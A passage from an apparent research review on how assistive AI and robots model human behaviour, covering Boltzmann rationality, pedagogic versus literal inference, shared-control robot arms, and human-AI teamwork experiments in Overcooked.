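A person has one policy and keeps it. The assistant starts with this distribution, which favours good policies, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. It predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

A simplified version of the commuter example has only three policies. Each commuter has a usual route, which they take on 90% of days, and they take each of the other two on 5%. Route B is the shortest, so suppose the assistant starts with a 60% probability that B is the usual route, a 30% probability that A is, and a 10% probability that C is.

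| Before day | Chance of route A if days are independent | Chance of route A after updating on earlier days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 30.5% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 30.5% | 90.0% |

One morning on route A is enough to change the prediction, because a commuter who usually took B would rarely take A. The assistant can then pick a café on the right road, though it still doesn't know why the commuter goes that way.

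The method also depends on knowing the reward. If the assistant also had to infer the reward, four days on route A could mean either a habit or a preference for it. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference because it predicts behaviour better, but they leave that for future work.

### Representing every possible policy

Most tasks have far too many policies to list, since a policy sets the probability of every action in every state. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network that takes two inputs, the current state and a list of random numbers called a latent vector. Each latent vector produces a different policy. A new vector represents a new person, and keeping the same vector makes that person's behaviour consistent across states.

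In one example, a person on a grid walks round an obstacle to pick apples from a tree and carries them back to a basket. The network had a latent vector of two numbers and learned, without being told to, to use one for the person's direction on the way to the tree and the other for the direction on the way back. After seeing a few steps, the assistant could infer the numbers and predict which way the person would go next time.

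The researchers trained the network to produce policies that earn a high reward but differ from one another. Variety is hard to measure directly, so they trained a second network to distinguish these policies from ones drawn without regard to reward, and trained the first network to make this difficult. In the starting distribution they chose, which ignores reward, people mostly do the same thing each time they are in the same state. This distribution predicted real players better than one in which people act more randomly.

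To predict someone's next action, an assistant has to work out which latent vectors fit their actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan first tried estimating this directly, but the method was slow and couldn't represent two very different explanations at once. Their better method avoids this estimation and requires no recordings of people. They sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next action from everything that came before.

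On the apple-picking grid, the new model predicted simulated people best when they always went the same way round. More surprisingly, it also beat the Boltzmann model on people who chose a direction at random on every trip. The new model learned that these people never turned back halfway, while the Boltzmann model still assigned some probability to turning back.

### Predicting players in *Overcooked*

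The main test used Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing the soup-making game *Overcooked*. The players' goal was clear, so a mistaken reward is unlikely to explain bad predictions. Each model predicted a player's next action at every moment of a game lasting about three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan scored the models by the probability each assigned to the action the player took.

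In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model and a model trained by self-play predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution came close to behaviour cloning, although the cloned model had learned from other people's games in the same kitchen and the policy distribution had only the current game to learn from. In one kitchen after another, a player repeatedly made the same poor move in the same situation. The policy distribution learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a better one.

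In an appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan report that the Boltzmann model predicted people better when they left out the "stay" actions, in which the player did nothing, but still not as well as behaviour cloning or their own model. Most of the recorded actions were "stay". The game divides three minutes into about 1,200 steps, nearly seven a second, so many of these pauses may reflect how fast people press keys rather than how well they plan.

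Another model used the same method of learning from a player's earlier actions but started from random policies, with no information about the cooking game's reward. With pauses included, its scores rivalled those of the best models, mostly because it kept predicting that players would stay put. It did badly once the pauses were removed, so the new model's success on purposeful actions does depend on information about what the players were trying to achieve.

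On those actions, the new model picked the right one slightly less often than behaviour cloning did. The comparison with the Boltzmann model is also limited, because the researchers set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players. They chose 10 because it was roughly the lowest value at which the simulated cooks still scored points. A Boltzmann model with a fitted β might have predicted people a little better, but it still couldn't have learned a player's habits.

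### Playing with a proxy human

To test whether the better predictions led to better help, Laidlaw and Dragan trained an assistant to work with each human model, then paired every assistant with a proxy human instead of live players. They cloned the proxy from recordings that they had not used to train the cloned model under test. They relied on Carroll and colleagues' finding that scores with such a proxy correlated with scores with real people.

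Assistants trained with the Boltzmann model mostly did poorly. Those trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution did better in all three kitchens and approached the scores of assistants trained with a cloned human model. The cloned model still did better in some cases, such as a kitchen where neither player can make soup alone. The test may favour the cloned model, though, because the proxy is also a cloned model and could share some of its quirks.

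The researchers expected a further gain from giving the assistant a memory of the person's earlier actions, so that it could adapt to their habits during the game, but this made little difference. They suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train. Practising with many plausible partners was therefore enough to produce the improvement, without the assistant recognising an individual's habits. Each kitchen had only one proxy, so the test can't show how useful adaptation would be with a range of real people, who differ much more.

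Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in their Minecraft building task. Rational and Boltzmann-like models produced the least helpful assistants. The best human models started by imitating recorded builders, then added planning by searching for good moves. This fits the *Overcooked* results, where neither the reward alone nor past behaviour alone was enough to predict purposeful actions without a large set of recordings.

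### When people act in order to teach

The models so far assume that people act as if the assistant weren't watching. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may act differently, like the person in the paperclip example who makes one of each item to signal indifference. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls people literal if they just pursue their goal and pedagogic if they choose actions that reveal it. It calls a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is learning from.

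One example is a robot that learns whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, concludes that grass is forbidden with probability two-thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have used it. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

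Milli and Dragan prove that this risk is lopsided. In any game where the person and the robot share a reward, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof compares each pair in the ranking with the next. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for that person. With a literal robot, a person who tries to teach does at least as well as one who doesn't. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for that person. A designer who doesn't know how people will behave therefore risks less with a literal robot.

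The proof assumes that teaching never backfires and that the robot's model of each kind of person is exact. To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each person crossed grids with tiles of three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own. Many of these teachers took detours over several safe colours or walked in loops on them.

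The robot had to infer which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot learning from literal people did worse than a literal robot learning from teachers. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even when both learned from teachers. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but the pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did in simulations with ideal teachers.

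Part of the explanation is that some people who were asked to teach didn't teach as the model predicts. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

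### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan replaced the pedagogic robot's human model with a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models. The mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model did alone, but the robot's inferences didn't improve.

They show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting people's actions and worse at inferring their goals. Adapted to the robot arm, the example has nine people, three who want an object on the left and six who want one on the right. Of those who want the left-hand object, two push left and one pushes straight ahead. Of the other six, four push right and two push straight ahead. Model 1 has exactly these rates. Model 2 wrongly gives people who want the right-hand object a two-in-three chance of pushing straight ahead. The recorded pushes are four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2.

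When someone pushes straight ahead, a robot that starts at 50% for each object stays at 50% with Model 1, but with Model 2 it gives the right-hand object a probability of two thirds. Model 2's estimate is better, because two of the three people who pushed straight ahead wanted that object.

Model 2 does better here only because its mistake cancels a mistake in the robot's starting probabilities. The robot starts by treating the two goals as equally common, but twice as many people want the right-hand object. With the correct starting probabilities, Model 1 would also give the right-hand object a probability of two thirds, and no other model could do better on these data. The example is a reason to check a robot's assumptions together, not to prefer inaccurate models.

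Even with the right starting probabilities, an imperfect model can score well by predicting behaviour that has little to do with the person's goal. Predicting pauses in *Overcooked*, for example, improves a model's score but probably reveals little about what the player wants. Designers who need to infer goals should therefore test a model on recordings where the goal is known and check how often the model identifies it.

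### The case for expecting to be taught

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, responds to Milli and Dragan by pointing out a drawback of the literal robot. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. They have stacked one block on another, and each has one left to place. In shape 1 both remaining blocks go at the side, while in shape 2 one goes at the side and one on top, in either order.

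Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability for Shape 1. The person wants Shape 1 and places a block at the side. A perfectly rational person who wanted Shape 2 would do this half the time, so the literal robot raises the probability of Shape 1 only to one third. It then puts a block on top and completes Shape 2. If the person had put their block on top instead, the result would also have been Shape 2, so they can't get the shape they want. It wouldn't help for the robot to assume the person is more rational. The paper calls this limit on the robot's confidence an inference ceiling, and it prevents Shape 1 whenever the starting probability is below one third.

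A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted Shape 2 would have put their block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side as a sure sign of Shape 1. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible teamwork if every goal has its own signal and sending that signal takes the person no extra effort. The robot can check these conditions quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of possible pairs of actions. Many tasks won't meet them, for example if the only clear signal is a long detour.

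The same example shows what happens when the person isn't teaching. The table gives the share of attempts that end in the right shape, assuming that 20% of people want Shape 1, everyone acts perfectly, and literal people choose at random between equally good moves.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal people | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic people | 80% | 100% |

These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pedagogic robot fails literal people who want Shape 2 and start at the side. In this example, it does better overall when more than half of people are teaching, and it succeeds 88% of the time when 70% are.

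The 2026 paper argues mainly about control rather than average success. With the pedagogic robot, there is always a move that gets the person what they want, so someone it misunderstands can learn to signal differently next time. With the literal robot, people who want Shape 1 have no such move. The pedagogic robot's advantage matters for people who use the same robot repeatedly, but it depends on their discovering how the robot interprets their actions. The paper tested its method only in calculations that assumed ideal people. Milli and Dragan's recordings suggest that people don't teach as the models predict, but those participants were preparing a lesson for another person and couldn't watch a robot's response and correct it.

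## Experiments with people steering machines

People steering a machine can see how it responds to each input and correct it straight away, which the teachers in Milli and Dragan's recordings couldn't do. In principle, this limits the harm from a wrong human model, because the person can overrule the machine before it finishes the wrong task. Studies with live participants show how much people have to correct the machine and whether a better human model reduces this.

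### The shared-control loop

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes the standard loop, which the arm in the tissue and cup example also follows. After each joystick input, the software updates the probability of each goal and chooses its own movement. The arm then combines the two movements, and the person responds to the result.

Many systems combine the two movements by blending:

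movement = α × robot's choice + (1 − α) × person's input

The number α, between zero and one, is the robot's share of control.

Some systems infer the person's goal from the arm's path, but the robot produces part of that path. If the robot guesses that the person wants the cup and pulls the arm towards it, the system then treats the path as evidence for the cup and becomes more confident, even if the guess is wrong and the person has given no new information. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating only on the joystick inputs. Their model still assumes that people steer as if the robot weren't helping, but some of their participants learned to let the robot do most of the steering and used the joystick only to correct it.

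The study compared two kinds of help. In predict-then-blend, the robot helps only with the most likely goal, taking a larger share of control as the arm nears an object. In the researchers' own method, the robot picks the movement with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the goals. If three objects stand in front of the arm, moving forward helps with all of them, so the robot can start helping before it knows which one the person wants.

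Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They were faster and used the joystick less with the averaging method. But they leaned towards predict-then-blend, with a mean preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-blend) to 7 (averaging). With so few people, the preference wasn't statistically reliable. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

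People who preferred blending often pushed against the averaging robot's movements. For one of them, the researchers worked out how the robot would have moved if it had known the goal, and the person's input sometimes opposed that movement too. This suggests the robot was wrong about how the person wanted to reach the object, an error that better goal inference wouldn't fix.

Systems from 2026 still use the Boltzmann model for the update. Liu and colleagues define the value of a push as the progress it makes towards the goal, minus a penalty for effort. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, compare the direction of the person's input with the direction in which the robot would move for each goal:

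P(input given goal) ∝ exp(β × (similarity + 1))

The similarity is 1 if the two directions match and −1 if they are opposite. With either formula, someone who consistently pushes the wrong way builds up evidence for the wrong goal, just as in the two-goal example.

### Carrying out what the user meant

Reddy and colleagues address this problem by learning what the user wrongly believes about the machine. They assume that the user follows the Boltzmann rule, but with values calculated from the physics the user imagines. They then search for the imagined physics that makes the user's recorded actions most probable, using tasks whose goals are known to the researchers.

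Several tasks are needed to rule out the explanation that the user thinks every button leads straight to the target. Suppose a user presses left when the target is on the right, and right when the next target is on the left. A belief that the buttons are swapped explains both presses with one set of rules, while a belief that every button leads to the target requires a new set for each target.

Simulations confirmed this. On a seven-by-seven grid, the researchers simulated people who had mixed up the four direction buttons, and the method learned their beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. Learning was much easier when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it changed from square to square. In another simulation, a person steered as if inertia didn't exist, and the method recovered that belief.

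The researchers also used the learned beliefs to infer rewards on the grid. A standard method inferred the wrong rewards when it assumed the person understood the buttons, but accurate ones when it used the learned beliefs. Learning the beliefs and the rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

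The software can help in real time without inferring the user's goal. It predicts the result the user expected from their input, then executes the action that comes closest to producing that result in reality. For example, when someone who ignores inertia lets go of the controls, the software fires a thruster against the drift.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*. The nine possible landing sites provided nine training tasks. Everyone played 45 games with help and 45 without, in varying order so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. For each participant, the software used a model trained on the unassisted games of earlier participants. The researchers then checked that a model trained on the participant's own games came out the same. The method was therefore correcting a misunderstanding that the players shared.

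The players seemed to underestimate gravity, much as players did when Hong and colleagues recorded them in a simplified version of the game. The learned model had a slower game speed than the real game, so forces were weaker and everything moved more gently. The players' actions would have made more sense in that slower game.

With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Both differences were highly significant, with p-values below 0.0001. The spacecraft flew 30% slower on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady it by switching quickly between thrusters. They also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

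| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

Although the software could replace any input, players' agreement that their actions were carried out did not fall. It rose slightly, but the rise wasn't statistically reliable. The rise in agreement with the statement about intended actions was reliable. The score for not crashing was still below the midpoint, so the game remained difficult.

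This is good evidence that software can help real people by modelling a false belief. But the study compared the method only with no help, not with an assistant that used the Boltzmann model and the real physics. Since the model mainly learned a slower game speed, software that damped the controls might also have helped. The method also doesn't correct bad plans, so if a short-sighted player understands the controls perfectly, the software will carry out their plan anyway.

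### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

Kwon and colleagues compared two human models in both surveys and a live task. One was the Boltzmann model, and the other was their model based on prospect theory, which they call risk-aware. The risk-aware model raises each gain to a power between zero and one, so that large gains count for less than they should, and it can multiply losses to make them count for more. It also replaces the probability p of an outcome with a weight:

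weight = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 0.6, for example, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13%.

In the first survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they drove on and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The researchers varied the chance of a red light, how much they told people about it, and whether people had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

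Most people stopped in every version. That was the right choice when the chance of a red light was 95%, but not when it was 5% and the expected cost of a ticket was only $25. Both models fitted the choices about equally well in the 95% case, but the risk-aware model fitted much better in the 5% case. When one option was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time, so they weren't simply careless.

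The next task was building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority chose the stable tower. As in the $100 example, the Boltzmann model can't predict this with any β, but the risk-aware model can. If perceived gains are the square roots of real ones, the stable tower is worth about 4.5 and the unstable one about 2.0 (0.2 × 10.2). With β set to 0.5, the risk-aware model predicts that people will choose the stable tower 77% of the time.

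The risk-aware model's good fit to the surveys is weak evidence that it correctly explains people's choices. The researchers scored each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, and the risk-aware model has six adjustable parameters, compared with one for the Boltzmann model. With six parameters, it can match a single percentage almost exactly.

The live study is therefore more informative. Ten people practised with a real robot arm and then built one tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted they would build the unstable one, so it reached for the wrong cup, got in people's way and had to replan. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants rated this robot more efficient, but their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

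This study directly compared the Boltzmann model with a model of a particular bias, using real people and a real robot, and modelling the bias helped. But the study was small, and the researchers chose a task in which the two models would disagree. The robot's model also included the true point values and chance of a collapse. In most homes a robot would have to estimate these, and an error in its estimates could look like a person's attitude to risk.

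### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

A designer who can't tell which mistakes people will make could build a robot that becomes cautious when its predictions fail. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do this by re-estimating β while the robot is running, treating it as a measure of how well the model predicts the person's behaviour rather than how rational the person is.

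Their example is a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone's software starts with probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after each step the person takes. It averages over these values to predict where the person will go next. A high β gives a narrow prediction along the direct path to the goal, and a low β spreads the prediction over much of the room. The drone rejects any path point where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%, so a lower β makes it stay farther from the person.

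A simplified example shows how quickly the estimate of β can change. Suppose each step goes either towards the goal, with value 1, or aside, with value 0, and the software allows only β = 0 and β = 5, starting at 50% each. A step aside has a probability of 50% if β is 0 but only 0.7% if β is 5. After one such step, the probability that β is 5 falls to 1.3%, and the drone predicts almost equal chances that the next step will go towards the goal or aside. It then takes about six steps towards the goal to bring the probability that β is 5 back to 50%. The real system gives less weight to older steps, so it can recover faster after the person returns to normal.

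To test this, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive version with two versions that kept β fixed, at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people stepped round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone stayed further from them than the other two did and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a destination that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept a similar distance, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

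The two fixed values were deliberately extreme, so a sensible value in between might have narrowed the gap. The recorded walkers also couldn't react to the drone, although the team separately demonstrated the system on a real drone flying around a person. The 1% limit isn't guaranteed over the whole flight, because the software uses the highest risk at any one moment as its estimate for the full path. This underestimates the risk, and the software relies on frequent replanning to compensate. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, uses specialised hardware to speed up the inference.

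### Corrections the robot can't explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot that learns from people. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and its owner pushes the arm down towards the table. If the robot's possible reward functions don't include distance from the table, none of them explains the push. An ordinary Bayesian robot still picks the least bad explanation, and may change its behaviour for no good reason.

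Bobu and colleagues' robot infers the reward and β together, so it has a separate estimate of β for each possible reward. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the reward weights so that these estimates are comparable. If β is low for every reward, none of the rewards the robot considers explains the input. At β = 0, the input is equally probable under every reward, so it doesn't change the robot's beliefs.

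They illustrate this with a robot arm that represents only efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration kept a cup as close to the table as possible, and the robot inferred the right reward with the highest available β. When a real person demonstrated the same preference less precisely, the robot inferred the right reward with a lower β. The last demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body. The robot could not represent that distance, so it spread its probability over all the rewards, at the lowest values of β.

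What the robot should do next depends on the job. If the robot and a person are carrying something together, it could stop and ask. If someone nudges it during a routine task, it could ignore the nudge. This prevents the robot from learning something false, but the arm keeps carrying cups too high and the owner has to keep pushing it down.

### When a wrong explanation fits well

Re-estimating β protects people only when the robot can't explain their behaviour. It doesn't protect the confused user in the two-goal example, because the wrong goal explains their behaviour better than the right one. The robot would become more confident if the user made the mistake more consistently. If they pressed the wrong way 95% of the time instead of 60%, the best-fitting β for the wrong goal would rise from about 0.4 to about 2.9.

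| What the person does | What the robot infers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Walks round a spill the drone can't detect | No known goal fits, so β is low | The drone keeps its distance |
| Pushes the arm for a reason it can't represent | No known reward fits, so β is low | The arm ignores the push, and the person has to repeat it |
| Consistently pushes the wrong way | The wrong goal fits, so β is high | The arm confidently helps with the wrong goal |

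Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward the robot knows may fit a person's input fairly well even though the person wants something else. The robot then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise. This becomes more likely as designers give the robot more possible rewards, because one of them will usually come close. More varied input would help, since a wrong reward that fits one correction may not fit the others. But it wouldn't help with the confused user, whose input points to the wrong goal in every session. A low β can also have several causes, such as a careless person, a missing goal or a bias, and it's impossible to tell which from the number alone.

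### People who change their minds

Most of these systems assume that the person wants the same thing throughout. Suppose someone using the tissue and cup arm, with β set to 2, pushes ten times towards the tissue and then decides they want the cup. They have to push ten times towards the cup to bring the odds between the two back to even. If the arm is already steering towards the tissue, it will pull against them.

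In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) try to detect when a person's goal changes. Their robot helps someone cook one of up to 30 recipes. It keeps several possible lists of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds each new action to every list. If a person who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate and none of the lists fits any recipe, the robot infers that they have switched recipes. It then looks for earlier actions that could still be useful, starting with those that many recipes share, such as chopping vegetables.

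The robot also tries to do the steps that many recipes share, which leaves the person with steps that reveal what they are making. This method identified the new recipe sooner and finished faster than three others, two of which assumed that the goal never changes. But its rule doesn't allow for mistakes, so the robot can't distinguish someone who picks up the chocolate by accident from someone who has changed their mind.

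Fu and colleagues deal with changing goals by repeatedly asking a language model what the person might want to do next. After the person opens the oven, for instance, the suggestions might include putting food in it. The system collects suggestions, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops when it estimates that at most 5% of further suggestions would be new.

Other features limit the damage from a wrong guess. No goal's probability can rise above 95%. With two goals, this caps the log-odds at about 2.9, so in the tissue and cup example two pushes would be enough to put the cup ahead, however long the person had been heading for the tissue. If, for every goal, the person's input points more away from the robot's suggested movement than towards it, the robot stops helping. When it does help, its share of control is only 10%, so the person can always overrule it.

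Twelve people used the system for tabletop tasks. They were about as fast and successful as when steering without help, but they spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the system to the alternatives. One alternative, CASPER, also uses an AI model to guess the goal, but it commits to a single guess and performs the whole task itself. It often guessed wrong, and tasks took longer because people had to keep overriding it until it guessed correctly.

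People succeeded at a set of unfamiliar tasks about two thirds of the time with a system called SAPS, and every time by their third attempt with Fu and colleagues' new system. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people repeated the tasks only with the new system. The study also compared whole systems, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the changing list of goals, the cap or the small share of control. None of these features corrects a consistent misunderstanding of the joystick, though the small share of control makes the resulting bad help easier to resist.

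### Keeping several human models

Re-estimating β can show that a model is failing but not what would work better. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) instead gives the robot several candidate models of the person. The simplest describes someone who ignores the robot. The researchers calculate the robot's best response to that person, then a human's best response to that robot, and so on. Each round adds a model of a person who thinks one step further about the robot.

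During use, the software predicts how the machine would move under each candidate and compares the predictions with what happens. It assigns more probability to candidates with small recent errors. The robot then picks the action that is best on average across the candidates, weighted by their probability. In simulations, its estimate of the person's behaviour improved over time, and it scored better on its objective than a robot that relied only on the most probable candidate.

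The approach can identify a pattern of behaviour rather than just detect that something is wrong, but only if the pattern is among the candidates. The candidates all model people who control the machine optimally, given what they assume about the robot. None models someone who confuses left and right or misjudges inertia. Researchers could easily add such models if they knew which mistakes to include, but the method hasn't yet been tested with real users, who might make other mistakes.

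### Making misunderstandings visible

Another option is to make goals easier to tell apart. Tung and colleagues use an optimiser to rearrange the objects on a table so that the movements towards them differ as much as possible. In their simulations with eight objects, this raised the accuracy of the system's final guess about the goal from 25% to 54%. Accuracy reached 100% in all the scenes with two to five objects. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that joystick errors are random. If someone consistently steered towards the wrong object, a clearer layout would increase the probability the system assigns to the wrong goal.

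Liu and colleagues instead make the robot's guess visible through the way the arm moves. Their robot exaggerates the difference between paths that start out alike, such as those to the tissue and the cup, by giving each possible movement a score:

legibility = ln P(movement given the inferred goal) − ln P(movement given the most similar other goal)

The probabilities come from the same Boltzmann model that the robot uses to interpret the person. The robot balances this score against getting closer to the goal.

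In a simulation with 20 participants and two neighbouring goals, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. People answered correctly 54% of the time when the robot gave ordinary help, hardly better than guessing, and 96% of the time when it moderately exaggerated its movements. Stronger exaggeration raised this to 99%, but some people found the robot too assertive.

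Another 15 people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With exaggerated movements, their joystick effort fell by 27%, while the average time rose from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. They also rated the robot as more intuitive, with scores rising from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

Seeing the robot's guess should help people catch a mistake early, even when its cause is unknown. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident in a wrong guess, but they warn that the same clear, assertive movements could then make the mistake harder for the user to ignore.

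## Experiments with people and AI partners on shared tasks

When a person and an AI agent each control their own character, the person can't push back against the agent's wrong moves, as someone steering a robot arm can. If the agent blocks a corridor or fetches the wrong thing, the person has to work around it. Many experiments on this kind of teamwork use the simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Both players know the goal, so the game mainly tests how well an agent handles its partner's actions.

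### Five kitchens and two clones

A soup needs three onions. Players carry them to a pot one at a time, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put it in a dish and take it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a player moves in one of four directions, stays put, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens pose different problems:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
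|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get past each other on a circular path |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round it, but this isn't obvious |

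Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online. They dropped incomplete games and games whose scores one person could have roughly matched alone, leaving 12 to 17 games for each kitchen. They split these at random into two halves and used behaviour cloning to train a model of a player on each half. One clone served as a practice partner for agents, and the researchers used the other, the proxy human, to test agents.

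They compared several agents:

- The self-play agent practised only with copies of itself.
- The population-trained agent practised in a group of three, in which the researchers regularly replaced the worst agent with an altered copy of the best.
- The joint planner calculated the best plan for both players, took its own first step, and recalculated after seeing what its partner did.
- The human-aware agent learned by reinforcement learning, with the clone as its partner.
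- The human-aware planner used the clone to predict its partner's moves and planned around them.

In most kitchens, the researchers first trained the human-aware agent through self-play, then gradually switched its partner to the clone. When the agent trained with the clone from the start, it tended to let the clone score all the points.

### The drop with a proxy human

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy human. They struggled to match the clone's score when it played in their place. The proxy's poor play explains only part of this, because a benchmark agent trained with the proxy itself did far better with it. The human-aware agent, which had trained with the other clone, came closer to the benchmark.

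The self-play agents had learned habits that worked only with copies of themselves. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only one of the two pots, so they waited for soup from that pot while their partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring they usually relied on both players going round in the same direction for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with a partner who didn't.

The researchers could test the planners in only two kitchens because of the computing time. The joint planner also did much worse with the proxy than with a copy of itself, largely because it planned for a partner that moves without delay, and people play much more slowly. The human-aware planner did well when the researchers gave it the proxy's exact policy, but when they gave it the other clone, a slightly wrong model of the same partner, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored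 little or nothing.

To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had the clone and the proxy always take their most likely action in these tests. Without randomness, a planner could repeat the same wrong prediction indefinitely, for example by waiting for the proxy to step aside while the proxy waited for the planner. The human-aware agent had trained with the same type of clone and did well, probably because its practice partner's actions varied. As in Swamy and colleagues' driving simulations, the value of a human model depended on how the agent used it.

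### A smaller advantage with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens, but with only one kind of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. A game lasted 400 steps, or about a minute.

The kind of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). The F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, would be close to 1 if the agents were equally good. The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with the human-aware agent outscored pairs of people.

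The researchers suggest that the advantage depended on the quality of the clone. The human-aware agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a very poor model of a human player. This fits the idea that a more accurate human model leads to better help, although five kitchens are too few to test it properly.

The researchers removed 41 games in which people weren't trying to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. These games were spread fairly evenly across the three agents. With them included, the human-aware agent's lead over the population-trained agent was still significant, but its lead over the self-play agent was just short of significance (p = 0.06). This weaker result is also relevant, because any widely used assistant will meet people who test its limits.

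Even without those games, the advantage was smaller than with the proxy. One likely reason is that the practice clone was more like the proxy than like a real person. The researchers also point out that people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same path, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way, which the proxy couldn't do. Such learning helps rigid agents most, because their behaviour is the most awkward for a partner to work round.

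A team's score can fail to show how much the person adapts to the AI. In *Overcooked* games described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people paired with an AI agent tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible change in the team's score. Pairs of people, who had to work out a shared strategy from scratch, improved from game to game. Because the score can miss this kind of adaptation, many later studies also ask players to rate their partners.

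### Is it realism or just variety?

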